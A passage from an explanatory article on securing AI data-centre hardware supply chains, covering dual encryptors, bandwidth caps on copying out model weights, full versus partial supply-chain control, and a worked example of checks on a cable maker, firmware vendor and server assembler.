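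Their most specific rule on diversity is that each link between data centres must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. This follows an NSA principle called the Rule of Two. If each manufacturer has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker can defeat both devices is 0.01 percent.

How an operator combines suppliers' devices matters as much as how many suppliers it has. An operator that buys half its servers from each of two makers gives a spy two ways in, because either maker's servers may hold the secret. If it instead protects a link with two encryptors in a row, one from each maker, the spy has to get past both. The link is less reliable, though, because it goes down if either device fails. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing, the link has about a 2 percent chance. The NIST text that accompanies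 this rule also warns that more variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

Under the draft, developers would also put a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. This works even if the hardware inside those systems is already compromised. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy out. The limit protects secrets, but not the model's integrity or the servers' availability.

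No developer can yet buy everything the draft requires. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin, depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial protections don't cover physical attacks. They leave open whether suitable chips will be available in time. They focus on measures that take years to prepare, because chip makers can't add such features at the last minute.

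### Control from mine to installation

A former intelligence official quoted by Harris and Harris thinks checks like these can't be enough, and that the only guaranteed defence is full control of the supply chain, from mineral extraction to the installation of every component. The official based this on the risks of other programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Harris and Harris accept the comparison because they expect superintelligence to be a weapon.

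The reasoning has some force, because an attacker needs only one step that the buyer doesn't control, and no affordable sample can rule out a single altered chip. But even full control doesn't guarantee security, because the people who run the chain can betray the buyer. The NSA controlled its own offices, and Edward Snowden still leaked its files on interdiction.

No single country can fully control the supply chain of a current AI server, either. The United States would have to replace Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories, Japanese glass cloth, Chinese gallium and hundreds of speciality chemicals. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) adds that American technology companies regularly buy Chinese circuit boards, optical transceivers and, more recently, liquid-cooling equipment. A weapon can often use older chips, but an AI developer that did so would fall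 behind its rivals. Harris and Harris themselves say that perfect security is impossible and that developers must balance security against speed.

Controlling a few critical parts is much more realistic. Harris and Harris propose a simple BMC that is easy to audit and fits into existing servers. They also propose government purchase guarantees to create demand for it. Thiergart and colleagues likewise include custom development of components whose supply-chain risk is unacceptable. A country could plausibly design and manufacture its own BMC within a few years, because a BMC doesn't need the most advanced production technology.

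### A cable maker, a firmware vendor and a server assembler

In an invented but typical case, an operator buys 10,000 servers that depend on three suppliers: a cable maker and a BMC firmware vendor with 60 staff each, and an assembler with 20,000.

| | Cable maker | Firmware vendor | Server assembler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets it holds | Cable lengths and connector positions | Source code and signing key | Full drawings and delivery schedule |
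| Worst tampering | Cables that fail or overheat | Control of all 10,000 servers | Altered boards in selected servers |
| Time to replace it | Weeks | A year or more | Many months |
| Main checks | Electrical tests, stock, second source | Code review, protected key, attestation, isolated BMC network | Board inspection, attestation, custody records, flow-down |

The cable maker needs only light checks. The operator can test 299 cables from each large delivery, which gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty cable if 1 percent are faulty. A few weeks' stock and a second supplier cover a stoppage. An expensive security certificate would protect little, because the firm holds almost no secrets. If the cables contain chips, as optical cables do, light checks are not enough, and the operator also has to ask who writes the firmware and how the cables check updates.

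The firmware vendor has the same number of staff but deserves some of the strictest checks. An outside reviewer should examine each release, and a second team should build it from the same source code to confirm that the result matches the vendor's version. The signing key belongs in a tamper-resistant device that takes two people to operate. The operator can also require its own signature, attest every server at start-up, and isolate the BMCs in case these checks fail. It should keep a copy of the source code and build tools so that another firm could take over if the vendor closed. If the vendor can't afford these measures, the operator could pay for them, since even $500,000 a year would come to only $50 per server.

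The assembler probably has certificates and a security department, and answers every questionnaire well. It also has hours of physical access to each machine and may send overflow work to subcontractors, so the operator still needs to inspect its products. After delivery, the operator should choose its own sample of boards, X-ray them and compare them with the approved design. It should also check every serial number against the factory's records, and wait until the servers arrive before deciding which ones will do sensitive work. The contract should extend the security terms to subcontractors and require the assembler to give notice before it moves production to another factory.
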